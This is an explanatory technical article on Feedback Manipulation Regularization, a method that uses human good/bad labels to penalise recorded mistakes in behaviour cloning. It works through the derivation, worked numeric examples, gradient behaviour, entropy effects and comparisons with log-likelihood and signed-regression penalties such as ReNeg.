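# Evaluative Feedback as a Corrective Regularizer in Imitation Learning: How It Works and When It Helps

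## What does behaviour cloning get wrong that human feedback could correct?

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a task from recordings of someone doing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, vehicles and simulated characters, often because the right behaviour is easier to show than to write down as a formula. Supervised fine-tuning of large language models is also a form of imitation learning. The simplest method, behaviour cloning (BC), copies whatever the recordings contain, including mistakes. People can help by reviewing the recordings and marking individual actions as good or bad. A term added to the training objective can then lower the probability of the actions marked as bad, while the rest of the objective still trains the machine to copy the recordings. The added term is a regularizer, and it is corrective because it counteracts specific errors in the data.

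### Copying as a loss function

A policy is a rule for acting, and π(a|s) is the probability it assigns to action a in state s. The state is whatever information the learner has at that moment. A demonstration is one run through the task, stored as a sequence of states and the demonstrator's actions in them. The demonstrator is often a person steering a robot by remote control, though *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also counts scripted controllers and trained policies.

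Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, built a navigation task in which a simulated agent starts somewhere in the upper right of a walled arena and has to reach a fixed goal. The agent measures distances by lidar but cannot detect the arena's hazards. The task has two versions. In PathM, the agent should cut diagonally through a narrow corridor free of hazards. In PathBB, it should follow the right-hand wall, then the bottom wall, and enter the goal from below. The expert data are 50 human demonstrations of the intended route for each version, all of which reach the goal without a violation. The imperfect data are 50 runs, also recorded by people, that explore the arena and circle the goal but never enter it, so they mix wanted and unwanted behaviour. Most of these runs pass diagonally through the middle, so they contain many stretches that suit PathM and few that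 suit PathBB.

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded state-action pair as a separate training example. For a data set of N pairs the loss is

L_BC(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The formula comes from asking how probable the recordings would be if the policy had produced them. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded actions gives the likelihood, taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. With natural logarithms, a recorded action to which the policy gives probability 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the sum. At probability 0.1 it contributes 2.30, and at 0.01 it contributes 4.61. Training therefore pushes hardest on recorded actions that the policy considers unlikely, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the action was a sensible one. The method assumes, as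 *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* puts it, that the expert acts optimally.

### Three sources of error

A cloned policy can fail because it was trained on too few demonstrations, because the demonstrations contained mistakes, or because its own actions lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

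Scarcity is easiest to see when the states form a finite list and the policy has a separate entry for each. The cloning loss then has an exact solution, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, write as a ratio of counts:

π(a|s) = n(s,a) / n(s).

Here n(s) is the number of times the demonstrations visit state s, and n(s,a) is the number of times the demonstrator took action a there. In a state that no demonstration visits, the policy picks an action at random. Fewer demonstrations leave more such states, so the natural remedy is more expert data. When Poole and Lee cloned only 10 expert demonstrations of PathM, the policy reached the goal in 71% of episodes and broke the intended constraint on about 17% of its time steps, although its training data contained no violations. For PathBB, the figures were 85% and 7%.

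Collecting more demonstrations does not correct the mistakes people make when giving them. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes these mistakes to hard tasks, distraction, hurry, or the difficulty of coordinating a dexterous robot arm. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) adds operational constraints and differences in operator skill. Earlier work by Mandlekar and colleagues, cited in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), attributed a large fraction of the variation in policy performance to operator skill.

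Behaviour cloning reproduces a demonstrator's mistakes in proportion to how often they appear in the data. Suppose the recordings contain six visits to the same junction. The demonstrator turned towards a hazard in five of them and took the safe corridor in one. If p is the probability of the bad turn, the average loss over these six examples is −(5 log p + log(1 − p))/6, which is lowest at p = 5/6, so the cloned policy makes the bad turn five times out of six. A policy that takes the corridor five times out of six has an average loss of 1.52 at this junction, against 0.45 for the cloned policy, so training moves away from the better behaviour. Collecting a hundred times as much data in the same proportions leaves the probability of the bad turn at 5/6. Repeating the good example so that it appears five times, a repair that Poole and Lee apply to whole expert demonstrations when these are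 scarce, only lowers that probability to 1/2.

Real policies are neural networks that share parameters across many states, so the proportions hold only approximately. Policies that output a single continuous action, however, usually train on squared error, which is lowest at the average of the demonstrated actions. If five demonstrations turn 30 degrees left and one turns 30 degrees right, the average is a turn of 20 degrees left, which nobody demonstrated. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, warn that this kind of averaging often produces unnatural or ineffective actions.

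Li and colleagues turned the counting argument into a bound on performance. Let η be the fraction of demonstrations that come from the expert, V_E the expert's expected total reward, V_B that of whoever produced the other demonstrations, |S| the number of states, H the length of an episode and N_tot the total number of demonstrations. Cloning everything together falls short of the expert by at most, up to a constant factor,

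(1 − η)(V_E − V_B) + |S| H² log(N_tot) / N_tot.

The right-hand term is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. More data does not reduce the left-hand term, which is the loss due to mistakes in the demonstrations. When one demonstration in six comes from the expert, that term equals five sixths of the gap between the two demonstrators. Li and colleagues also constructed a task on which no amount of data avoids a loss of that order.

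Imperfect data are not always this harmful. If the imperfect demonstrations never enter a state that the expert visits, the mistake term drops out of the same analysis, because the bad actions are never counted alongside the good ones. Experiments by Li and colleagues on four simulated walking and running tasks fit this account. When they added data to a single expert trajectory, cloning produced a worse policy if the added data included noisy actions in the expert's own states, and a better one if the data came from the training history of a steadily improving agent. In robot experiments in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), removing weak demonstrations helped on a task called Transport, but removing almost any demonstration hurt on another called Square.

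In the navigation task, Poole and Lee cloned 25 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations together. The policy reached the goal in 37% of episodes on PathM and 34% on PathBB, far below what 10 expert demonstrations achieved alone. Few of the imperfect runs go near the PathBB route, but they probably lowered success there because all runs begin in the same part of the arena and most of the imperfect ones leave it diagonally, so the two sets of data conflict just where the agent commits to a route.

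The remaining source of error, covariate shift, is the gap between the states in the training data and the states that the trained policy reaches. It arises because, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a robot's actions change both its environment and its next observations. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* with a car approaching a yellow light. In recordings of human driving, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A cloned policy can come to depend on that pattern. If it brakes once by mistake, that action becomes part of the input to its next decision, so it brakes again and soon reaches situations that no human driver showed it how to recover from.

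This is why a low error on held-out recordings is poor evidence of good driving. The recordings cover states the human reached, but the policy has to act in the states it reaches itself. However, Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning gives excellent results on several standard benchmarks, where the policy is flexible enough to represent the expert's behaviour and data are plentiful. How quickly errors build up elsewhere depends on how well the demonstrations cover the states the policy will visit.

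Human judgement of recorded actions most directly addresses mistakes in the data, because a person can point out a bad action that was recorded along with its state. Its value against scarcity and covariate shift is less obvious, because it adds no states that the recordings lack.

### What counts as a mistake

A competent agent can still make mistakes in this sense. Poole and Lee distinguish aptitude (competence at the task) from alignment (keeping to the intended way of doing it). On the navigation task, they measure aptitude by the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, and alignment by a misalignment score, the share of time steps on which the agent breaks the intended constraint.

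Their simulated hopping robot shows how far reward and intended behaviour can diverge. In the expert demonstrations, the robot hops slowly, under a speed limit. The imperfect demonstrations come from an agent trained without the limit, and most of them exceed it. A policy cloned from 25 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations got 1.26 times the expert's return (the task's ordinary total reward) but broke the speed limit on 51% of its steps. Keeping only the highest-scoring demonstrations would have favoured the wrong ones, since the fast hops are mistakes only because a person wants the robot to hop slowly. An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by standing still on safe ground, which gives it a perfect misalignment score but never gets it to the goal.

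### What a person can supply

People can express their intention to the learner in several ways. Welte and Rayyes divide feedback into corrective, which concerns how to improve an action, and evaluative, which concerns how well the learner did. They count preferences as a relative form of evaluative feedback, but it helps to treat preferences separately from other evaluative feedback because they have their own weakness.

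| Feedback | What the person must know | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | What to do instead | A better action, or the direction of one |
| Evaluative | Whether this action was acceptable | A good or bad label on one action |
| Preference | Which of two behaviours is better | An ordering of the two |

Corrective feedback gives the learner the most information but requires the most skill, because the person must be able to do the task. Evaluative feedback requires only that the person can recognise good and bad performance, but a "bad" label does not specify what would have been good. Poole and Lee's simulated walking robot has 3⁶, or 729, possible actions in every state, so a bad label on one action leaves 728 others to consider. For this reason, Welte and Rayyes expect a learner with evaluative feedback to rely heavily on its own exploration, which can be dangerous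 on a physical robot.

Demonstrations can fill much of that gap. At the junction with five bad turns and one good one, the recordings already include the good turn, so labelling the other five as bad is enough to single it out. If every recorded action in a state is bad, the labels still discourage those actions but don't identify a better one.

Preferences are easy to give, but they are only relative. If an agent crosses a hazard for three steps in one clip and ten in another, a person can correctly prefer the shorter crossing, and a learner trained on that preference will favour it, even though both crossings are violations. The learner receives the same ordering whether the person would score the clips −3 and −10 or 10 and 3, so the comparison does not show where acceptable behaviour begins. Random pairing makes this problem common. Among 10 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations, 69%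 of randomly drawn pairs contain two imperfect demonstrations, and only 28% contain one of each kind.

Poole and Lee overstate their case when they conclude that preferences are "fundamentally insufficient" where a task demands precise behaviour over many steps. Deliberately pairing acceptable clips with unacceptable ones, which they mention, produces comparisons that distinguish the two. But whoever picks the pairs must already know which clips are acceptable, and could have labelled them directly.

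### Putting the judgement into the loss

A regularizer enters training by simple addition:

total loss = imitation loss + weight × regularizer.

The imitation loss measures how badly the policy fits the recordings. The regularizer measures another property that the designer wants to keep small, and its weight sets how much fit to give up to reduce that property.

The usual regularizers, as Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, limit how much a policy's behaviour changes when the state changes, which helps against sensor noise. One penalises large network parameters. Others penalise the policy's Jacobian, which records how strongly each part of the action responds to each part of the state, or the Fisher information, its counterpart for policies that output probabilities. Christie and colleagues object that a policy should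 respond to some changes. A robot closing a coffee machine should ignore a banana that has moved but respond if the machine has moved, and a uniform penalty weakens both responses. In their simulations, such penalties often did worse than plain cloning. Their own regularizer, which encourages the policy to ignore the same changes in neighbouring states, raised a real robot arm's average success rate on three tasks from 18% to 57%.

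Even that regularizer contains no information about which recorded actions were wrong. At the junction, all six examples share one state, so limiting sensitivity to the state has no effect. Shrinking the network's parameters brings the two actions' probabilities closer together, which can lower the probability of the bad turn from 5/6 towards 1/2 but not below it. Lowering it further requires a term that treats the two actions differently, and a person has to indicate which action is worse.

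A feedback label, h, supplies it. The label is a number attached to each recorded pair, negative for bad, positive for good and zero where the person gave no feedback. A regularizer built from these labels can increase with π(a|s) wherever h is negative. The cloning loss still raises the probability of the five bad turns while the new term lowers it, and the net effect depends on the term's weight and exact form. Poole and Lee's Feedback Manipulation Regularization (FMR) is one such term, designed to work with any imitation loss.

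## How does a feedback label become a penalty, and how far does it move the policy?

FMR derives its penalty from the difference between the policy in training and an adjusted version of that policy, in which actions labelled bad are less likely and actions labelled good are more likely. Poole and Lee show that each pair labelled bad adds a penalty proportional to the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action.

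### From a label to a loss term

The label first becomes a set of temperatures. A temperature is usually a single number that divides all of a policy's action scores, and a high one makes the choice of action more random. FMR instead gives each action its own temperature, τ, and divides the action's probability by it. A temperature above 1 therefore suppresses an action relative to the others. For a recorded pair with label h, the temperatures are:

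- with no feedback (h = 0), 1 for every action;
- with negative feedback, β^|h| for the recorded action and 1 for all the others;
- with positive feedback, 1 for the recorded action and β^|h| for all the others.

Poole and Lee set the feedback base, β, to 10 in most of their experiments, so a label of −1 gives the bad action a temperature of 10 and a label of −3 gives it a temperature of 1,000.

After the division, the probabilities may no longer add up to 1. Dividing them all by their sum, Z, repairs this and gives the target policy:

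π_τ(a|s) = π(a|s) / (τ(a) Z), where Z = Σ π(a|s) / τ(a).

Suppose a state offers two actions, each with probability 0.5, and one is labeled −1. The division by 10 lowers that action's probability to 0.05, and rescaling raises it to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

The next step measures how far the policy is from this target with a KL divergence. FMR uses the reverse form, which weights each action by the probability that the policy in training gives it. Substituting the target into the definition splits the divergence into two parts:

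Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π_τ(a|s)] = Σ π(a|s) log τ(a) + log Z.

The sum on the right-hand side is the average of log τ over the actions that the policy might take, or E[log τ] for short. Poole and Lee keep this sum, drop log Z, average over the recorded states and add the result to the imitation loss:

total loss = imitation loss + α E[log τ].

The penalty weight, α, is usually 1. Some imitation methods train a critic, a network that estimates the long-run value of each action. FMR can also be applied to a critic after a softmax function converts the critic's values into probabilities.

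The average over recorded states stands in for an average over the states that the trained policy will reach. This assumes coverage, meaning that the recordings include the states the policy will visit, or states similar enough for the network to treat them alike. For instance, most of the imperfect navigation runs cross the arena diagonally, so their labels give little direct guidance about the route along the bottom wall.

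### The penalty in plain form

Only unwanted actions have a temperature above 1, and for each of them log τ equals |h| log β. The average therefore reduces to the probability of taking an unwanted action, multiplied by |h| log β:

- cost of a negative label: |h| · log β · π(a|s);
- cost of a positive label: |h| · log β · (1 − π(a|s)).

With β = 10, log β is 2.30. The penalty for a pair labelled −1 is 2.30 if the policy always takes the bad action, 1.15 if it takes that action half the time, and zero if it never does.

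Expanding the positive cost gives |h| log β − |h| log β π(a|s). The first term does not depend on the policy, so training cannot change it. Both costs therefore reduce to −h log β π(a|s), and minimising this is the same as maximising h π(a|s). That product is the average feedback the policy would receive in the recorded state if every action other than the recorded one scored zero. FMR therefore trains the policy to maximise this expected feedback at the recorded states, while the imitation loss trains it to copy the recorded actions.

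This equivalence explains why Poole and Lee found negligible differences in performance when they tested a "generalized" temperature, β^(−h), which changes only the recorded action's temperature, even when the feedback is positive. The loss for a positive label is then −|h| log β π(a|s), and Poole and Lee object that a negative loss is harder to interpret. The two versions of the loss differ by the constant |h| log β, so they have identical gradients and should train the same policy. On PathBB with 25 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations, both reached the goal in 88% of episodes, with misalignment of 7.3% for the original and 5.3% for the generalized version. That gap most likely reflects chance differences between training runs, so it is a useful reference for judging other small gaps in the same experiments.

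Poole and Lee present the generalized version as a straightforward way to handle continuous actions. However, π(a|s) then becomes a probability density, which has no upper limit, so a policy could keep lowering its loss on an action labelled good by concentrating more and more tightly around it.

FMR's two settings, α and β, affect the penalty only through the product α log β, although Poole and Lee tuned them separately. Raising β from 10 to 1,000 therefore triples the penalty, as does raising α from 1 to 3.

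FMR's penalty counts only the label on the action itself, whereas reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards that follow an action. If an agent turns towards a hazard and enters it two seconds later, the penalty discourages the turn only if the turn has its own label, even if the steps inside the hazard are labelled.

### Why the normalising term has to go

Dropping log Z changes what training does. Let p be the probability of a single action labelled −1, with β = 10. Then Z = 1 − 0.9p, and the full divergence is

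2.30p + log(1 − 0.9p).

The divergence is zero at p = 0, as it should be, but also at p = 1. If the policy always takes the bad action, dividing that action's probability by 10 and rescaling returns it to 1, so the target equals the policy. Between these points, the divergence rises to a peak of 0.62 near p = 0.68 and then falls, so beyond the peak, reducing the divergence makes the bad action more likely.

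At the junction with five recorded bad turns and one good one, cloning gives the bad turn a probability of 0.83, which is beyond the peak. If all five bad turns carry the label −1, adding the full divergence to the cloning loss with α = 1 raises that probability to 0.96. With log Z removed, the same labels and settings lower it from 0.83 to 0.38.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) drops the normalising term when updating its policy, but the justification does not apply to FMR as written. *Soft Actor-Critic* moves the policy towards a target built from value estimates for the old policy. The normalising term depends only on the old policy, so it stays constant while training adjusts the new one and does not affect the gradient. FMR builds its target from the policy in training, so its normalising term, Z, changes with every update.

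The omission is legitimate if training treats the target as fixed. Suppose the learner builds the target from a frozen copy of the current policy and then takes one small training step. Z is then a constant. Before the step, the policy and its copy are equal, so the divergence between them is at its minimum and has zero gradient. The gradient of the full expression therefore comes only from E[log τ] and equals the gradient that FMR uses.

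How far the penalty moves the policy also depends on how often the learner renews the copy. If it copied the cloned policy at the junction once and kept that copy, the target would give the bad turn a probability of 1/3, and the penalty alone would stop moving the policy once it reached that value. FMR's gradient corresponds to making a new copy before every step. Each copy gives the bad turn a lower probability than the last, so the penalty alone would keep pushing that probability towards zero.

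### A worked example

In practice the penalty does not act alone. Take a state with two possible actions, and suppose the recordings contain one good pair and one bad pair, with the label −1 on the bad one. Cloning alone would give each action a probability of 0.5. With α = 1, β = 10 and both terms averaged over the same two pairs, the total loss is

½ [−log p − log(1 − p) + 2.30p].

The first term comes from cloning the bad pair, the second from cloning the good pair, and the third is the penalty. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

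1/p − 1/(1 − p) = 2.30.

The solution is p = 0.27. FMR has roughly halved the probability of the mistake.

For other cases, let r be the number of good pairs divided by the number of bad pairs, and let c = α|h| log β be the strength of the penalty. The condition becomes 1/p − r/(1 − p) = c, which gives these results with β = 10:

| Recorded pairs in the state | Label on each bad pair | α | Probability of bad action, cloning alone | With FMR |
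|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 good, 1 bad | −3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 good, 1 bad | −1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 1 good, 5 bad | −1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 10 good, 1 bad | −1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No good, 1 bad | −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

None of these probabilities reaches zero, because the bad pair stays in the cloning loss. Lowering p can reduce the penalty on a pair labelled −1 by at most 2.30, but the cloning loss on the same pair grows without limit as p approaches zero. The condition also implies that p is always below 1/c, which gives a quick upper bound for any setting. At the default settings, that bound is 0.43. Reducing the mistake's probability to 1% in the evenly split state would require an α of about 43 or, with α left at 1, a β of about 10⁴³.

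How much the remaining probability matters depends on how the agent chooses its actions. With five bad turns and one good one, FMR lowers the probability of the bad turn from 0.83 to 0.38, so the safe corridor becomes more likely. An agent that always takes its most probable action would switch from always making the bad turn to never making it. An agent that samples actions according to their probabilities would still make the bad turn more than a third of the time, and would get safely through ten such junctions in a row in less than 1% of attempts.

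The penalty hardly changes the probability of a rare mistake. With ten good pairs and one labelled mistake, the bad action's probability falls only from 0.09 to 0.08. Removing the bad pair from the data would reduce that probability to zero in this idealised state.

In the last row of the table, every recorded action in a state is bad. FMR still reduces the mistake's probability to 0.43, but the other 0.57 has to go to actions that nobody recorded there. The penalty has no effect in this case unless c is above 1. Otherwise, the total loss is lowest at p = 1, and the policy keeps making the mistake every time. With α = 1 and a label of −1, β must be above 2.72, so the lowest value that Poole and Lee tried, 1.5, is too low.

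Positive labels fit into the same calculation. With only two actions, a label of +1 on the good pair has the same effect as a label of −1 on the bad pair, since both penalise p. Using both labels lowers p from 0.27 to 0.17. With more actions, their effects differ. In the simulated walking robot's 729-action space, a negative label penalises one action, whereas a positive label penalises the other 728 together. Poole and Lee found that positive labels on the expert data helped this robot, and they attribute the benefit to the size of the action space.

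### Where the push is weak

The table shows where training would settle given unlimited time. How quickly it gets there depends on the gradient. A policy network typically outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A small increase in the bad action's logit raises its probability p by p(1 − p) times that increase. The penalty therefore pushes the logit down with strength c p(1 − p).

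Cloning the bad pair pushes the same logit up with a strength of 1 − p. Both weights appear in an analysis of language-model training by Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, who compare the usual loss, −log p, with the simpler 1 − p. At FMR's default settings the two forces on a bad pair labelled −1 compare as follows:

| Probability of bad action | Upward push from cloning the pair | Downward push from the penalty |
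|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The penalty is strongest when the policy gives the bad action an intermediate probability, and it fades as that probability, p, approaches 0 or 1. The penalty's downward push is c p times the upward push from imitating the action, so the two are equal at p = 1/c, or 0.43 by default. Below that point, training on the labelled pair still makes the bad action more likely, but by less than it would without the label. This is why adding one labelled mistake to ten good examples raises the bad action's probability from zero to 0.08. Any net downward pressure in such a state comes from the good examples.

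*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) explains the fading more generally. When a softmax policy maximises expected reward, the gradient for a given input nearly vanishes if the rewards of the actions the policy might take have a small standard deviation, whether the average reward is high or low. For a single label of −1, the feedback is −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). A policy that always makes the labelled mistake receives the same feedback every time, so a small change in its logits barely alters the average. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam do not solve the problem, because they normalise the gradient of a whole batch, and inputs with little variation in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest.

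*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows how slowly a policy can escape a near-certain wrong action. The task has a single state and three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training starts with a probability of 0.94 on the worst action and 0.01 on the best. Each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The best action's logit therefore grows very slowly at first, despite the high reward. The policy drifts towards a suboptimal action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape it.

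FMR's penalty has the same structure, with feedback in place of reward, so it can fail in the same way. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.94 to an action labelled −1, 0.05 to one labelled −3 and 0.01 to an unlabelled good action, and each label comes from one recorded pair. The average feedback is −1.09, so the action labelled −1 is slightly better than average. Its logit rises at a rate of 0.085 (before multiplying by α log β), while the good action's rises at only 0.011. The penalty moves probability away from the worst action, but most of that probability goes to the action labelled −1, which is also bad.

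The cloning loss usually prevents this trap. If the recordings include the good action in that state, cloning raises its logit with a strength of 0.99. The trap is a danger in states where every recorded action is bad, because both the penalty and the cloning loss fade as p approaches 1. The net push away from the mistake is about 130 times weaker at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.8. Adding the penalty only after cloning is complete would introduce it where it is weakest, so it helps that FMR is part of the loss from the start of training, when a new network usually has no near-certain mistakes to undo.

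Critics can cause the same problem from the start. Poole and Lee warn that softmax is highly sensitive to the scale of a critic's values, and that large values concentrate nearly all the probability on one action. If a critic values two actions at 20 and 10, softmax gives the first a probability of 0.99995. Labelling that action as bad then produces a push of only about 0.0001 on its value.

Because of the shape of the gradient, positive labels also mostly reinforce good actions to which the policy already assigns substantial probability. For a good action with probability q, a label of +1 multiplies the cloning pull by 1 + 2.30q. This more than doubles the pull at q = 0.5 but adds only about 2% at q = 0.01.

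Experiments on language models show the same dependence. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, a mathematics model trained on 1 − p alone averaged 36.5% accuracy on five benchmarks, against 22.7% with the usual loss. Before this training, the model already gave the training text a high probability. The usual loss did better on a type of puzzle absent from the models' earlier training. FMR keeps the cloning loss, so learning an unfamiliar good action does not depend on the label.

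### Where the freed probability goes

The other actions gain whatever probability the labelled action loses. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive how this probability is divided for a penalty with the same form as FMR's, applied to a language model's wrong answers. The penalty raises the logit of every other option in proportion to that option's current probability.

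Suppose a policy gives 0.6 to a labelled mistake, 0.3 to a second action and 0.1 to a third. Up to the common factor c, the penalty lowers the first logit at a rate of 0.24 and raises the others at 0.18 and 0.06. The second logit rises three times as fast as the third because the policy already gives the second action three times the probability. The correction therefore depends on what the policy has learned from the rest of the data. The label helps if the second action takes the safe corridor, but if that action is another, unlabelled mistake, the label makes it more likely.

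This can work well when the policy's other preferences are sound. Zhu and colleagues trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 problems using only its wrong answers, and the share of test problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. Performance declined noticeably when this training went on for hundreds of steps, but giving correct answers a small positive weight avoided the decline. In FMR, the imitation loss serves the same purpose throughout training. The two settings also differ in a way that matters for the fading gradient. The language model generates its own wrong answers during training, so the penalty stops once the model stops making them. FMR uses fixed recordings, so it keeps cloning and penalising the same mistakes until training ends.

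### Does feedback control entropy?

Poole and Lee describe FMR as a form of "human controlled entropy regularization". Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. They say negative feedback increases entropy to discourage unwanted actions, and positive feedback decreases it to reinforce preferred ones.

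The worked examples show that a negative label can either raise or lower the policy's entropy. At the junction with five bad turns and one good one, the penalty lowers the probability of the bad turn from 0.83 to 0.38, and entropy rises from 0.45 to 0.66. In the evenly split state, the same label at the same settings lowers the probability of the bad action from 0.50 to 0.27, and entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.59 because the policy now favours the good action.

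Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule for policy-gradient training. To a first approximation, and treating the actions as independent of one another, the change in entropy is proportional to

−E[A(s,a) · L(s,a) · π(a|s)],

where A is the action's advantage and L is its log-probability minus the policy's average log-probability. Penalising an action makes its advantage negative. If the action is more probable than average, L is positive and entropy rises. If the action is rare, L is negative and entropy falls. Rewarding an action has the opposite effects.

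The probability above which suppressing a mistake raises entropy depends on the number of actions. With two actions, this threshold is 0.5. If the walking robot's policy gave 5% to a labelled mistake and spread the rest evenly over the other 728 actions, the mistake would still be by far the most probable action, and suppressing it would raise entropy. Poole and Lee's description therefore holds more often when there are many actions and the policy favours the mistake, but it fails when the mistake's probability is already below the threshold.

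An entropy bonus, the usual way to regularise entropy, also treats the alternatives differently from FMR's penalty. Zhu and colleagues show that it lowers the logits of actions with above-average log-probability and raises the rest, whether or not those actions are sensible. For the policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bonus raises the second logit at a rate of 0.09 and the third at 0.14, so the least likely action gains most. FMR's penalty favours the second action over the third by three to one. A bonus would also lower the logit of a dominant action that was correct, whereas a negative label on a different action would not. In the language-model experiments, training on wrong answers alone kept entropy close to its starting level, while training on correct answers alone reduced it sharply.

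Poole and Lee's evidence on entropy is hard to interpret. They computed the entropy of policies trained with ReCOIL, one of the imitation methods in their experiments, and mapped it across the navigation arena. In the main text, they report that negative feedback raises entropy and positive feedback lowers it, but in the appendix with the maps, they report the reverse. They also write in the appendix that expert demonstrations "receive no feedback and therefore converge to high entropy by default". The penalty would not cause this, since a label of zero adds no loss, and cloning a consistent expert normally lowers entropy.

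One of the two descriptions may be a mistake. Both effects may also occur in the same arena, with entropy rising where the labelled mistake used to dominate and falling where it was already in the minority. A map of entropy cannot show whether the labels worked, because a policy that consistently avoids a hazard has the same entropy as one that consistently enters it. Comparing the probabilities of the labelled actions before and after adding the penalty would show this directly.

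## What other penalties push a policy away from labelled mistakes, and what keeps them stable?

Behaviour cloning raises the log-likelihood of every recorded action, so a natural way to correct for actions labelled bad is to lower theirs, by adding weight × log π(a|s) to the loss for each pair labelled bad. This term falls towards minus infinity as the action's probability approaches zero. FMR penalises the probability itself, so its penalty on a bad action cannot fall below zero.

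### A penalty with no lower bound

If the bad pair also stays in the cloning loss, it contributes −log π(a|s). A penalty weight of 1 cancels that contribution, which has the same effect as deleting the pair from the data. A smaller weight still trains the policy to imitate the mistake, but less strongly. With a weight above 1, the total loss has no minimum, because training can always lower it by making the bad action less likely.

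The gradient shows what happens once the action is already rare. With a softmax policy and a weight of 1, the log-likelihood penalty pushes the bad action's logit down with strength 1 − p, where p is the action's probability. The table sets this beside FMR's push, which is 2.30 p(1 − p) at the default settings:

| Probability of bad action | Push from the log-likelihood penalty | Push from FMR's penalty |
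|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Both penalties are weak against a near-certain mistake, but the log-likelihood penalty pushes hardest on actions that the policy has almost stopped taking.

This matters because a neural network shares its parameters across states. Suppose the penalty has a net weight of 1 after cancelling the cloning term. Lowering a bad action's probability from 0.01 to 0.000001 hardly changes the agent's behaviour, but it lowers the loss by 9.2, which more than offsets the increase from cutting a good action's probability in some other state from 0.9 to 0.0001. Training can therefore ruin useful behaviour to suppress a mistake that the agent had nearly stopped making.

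The penalty can also distort the choice among good actions in the same state. Like FMR's, it raises the logit of every other action in proportion to that action's current probability. Suppose the recordings contain one good action three times, another good action once, and one labelled mistake. Cloning only the good pairs would give the two good actions probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If training adjusts each logit separately, a penalty with a net weight of 1 drives these towards 0.83 and 0.17, and a net weight of 2 drives them towards 1 and 0. The penalty keeps shifting probability towards the likelier action even after the mistake's probability is near zero, although nobody labelled the other good action as bad. With FMR's penalty, training settles at the original three-to-one ratio.

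### Signed regression: ReNeg

The same difficulty appeared in early work on driving. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, wanted a car to learn how to recover from bad positions without making its own mistakes on the road. A human driver therefore swerved on purpose, within safe limits, so that the recordings contained both errors and recoveries. A person then scored the recorded actions from −1 to 1, because deleting the errors would waste data and supplying the correct steering angle for each one is hard without feeling the effect of the steering.

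ReNeg, their method, multiplies the usual squared error by the score:

loss = score × (recorded angle − predicted angle)².

A positive score pulls the prediction towards the recorded angle, and a negative score pushes it away. This is equivalent to the log-likelihood penalty for a policy whose actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, because the negative log-likelihood of an action is then its squared distance from the mean, up to a scale factor and a constant. Reversing the sign therefore removes the lower bound here too, and the push grows as the prediction moves further from the recorded angle, whereas for a softmax policy it levels off at the penalty's weight.

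Beck and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. The only recorded action in some state is −1, with a score of −1. The best action is +1, and the policy currently predicts −2. The loss is −(−1 + 2)², or −1, and a more negative prediction lowers it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction goes from −2 to −2.2 and then to −2.44, and after ten steps it has reached about −7.2. Each step increases the distance from the bad action by 20% and takes the policy further from the best one. A policy that started at 0 would move towards the best action at first, but it would pass +1 on the fourth step and keep going.

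An agent that explored would be less likely to diverge like this, because it would try actions on both sides of −2 and get better scores for those on the right, while fixed recordings only repeat the same bad example.

Good examples in the same state help only if they outweigh the bad ones, because the loss has a minimum when the scores add up to more than zero. That minimum is at the score-weighted average of the recorded angles. If a good action at +1 is scored 1 and a bad action at −1 is scored −0.5, the average is (1 + 0.5)/0.5, or 3, well beyond the good action. A second identical bad example brings the sum of the scores to zero, and the best prediction goes to infinity. In the actual network, a final tanh function kept the steering between −1 and 1, so the worst outcome was full lock.

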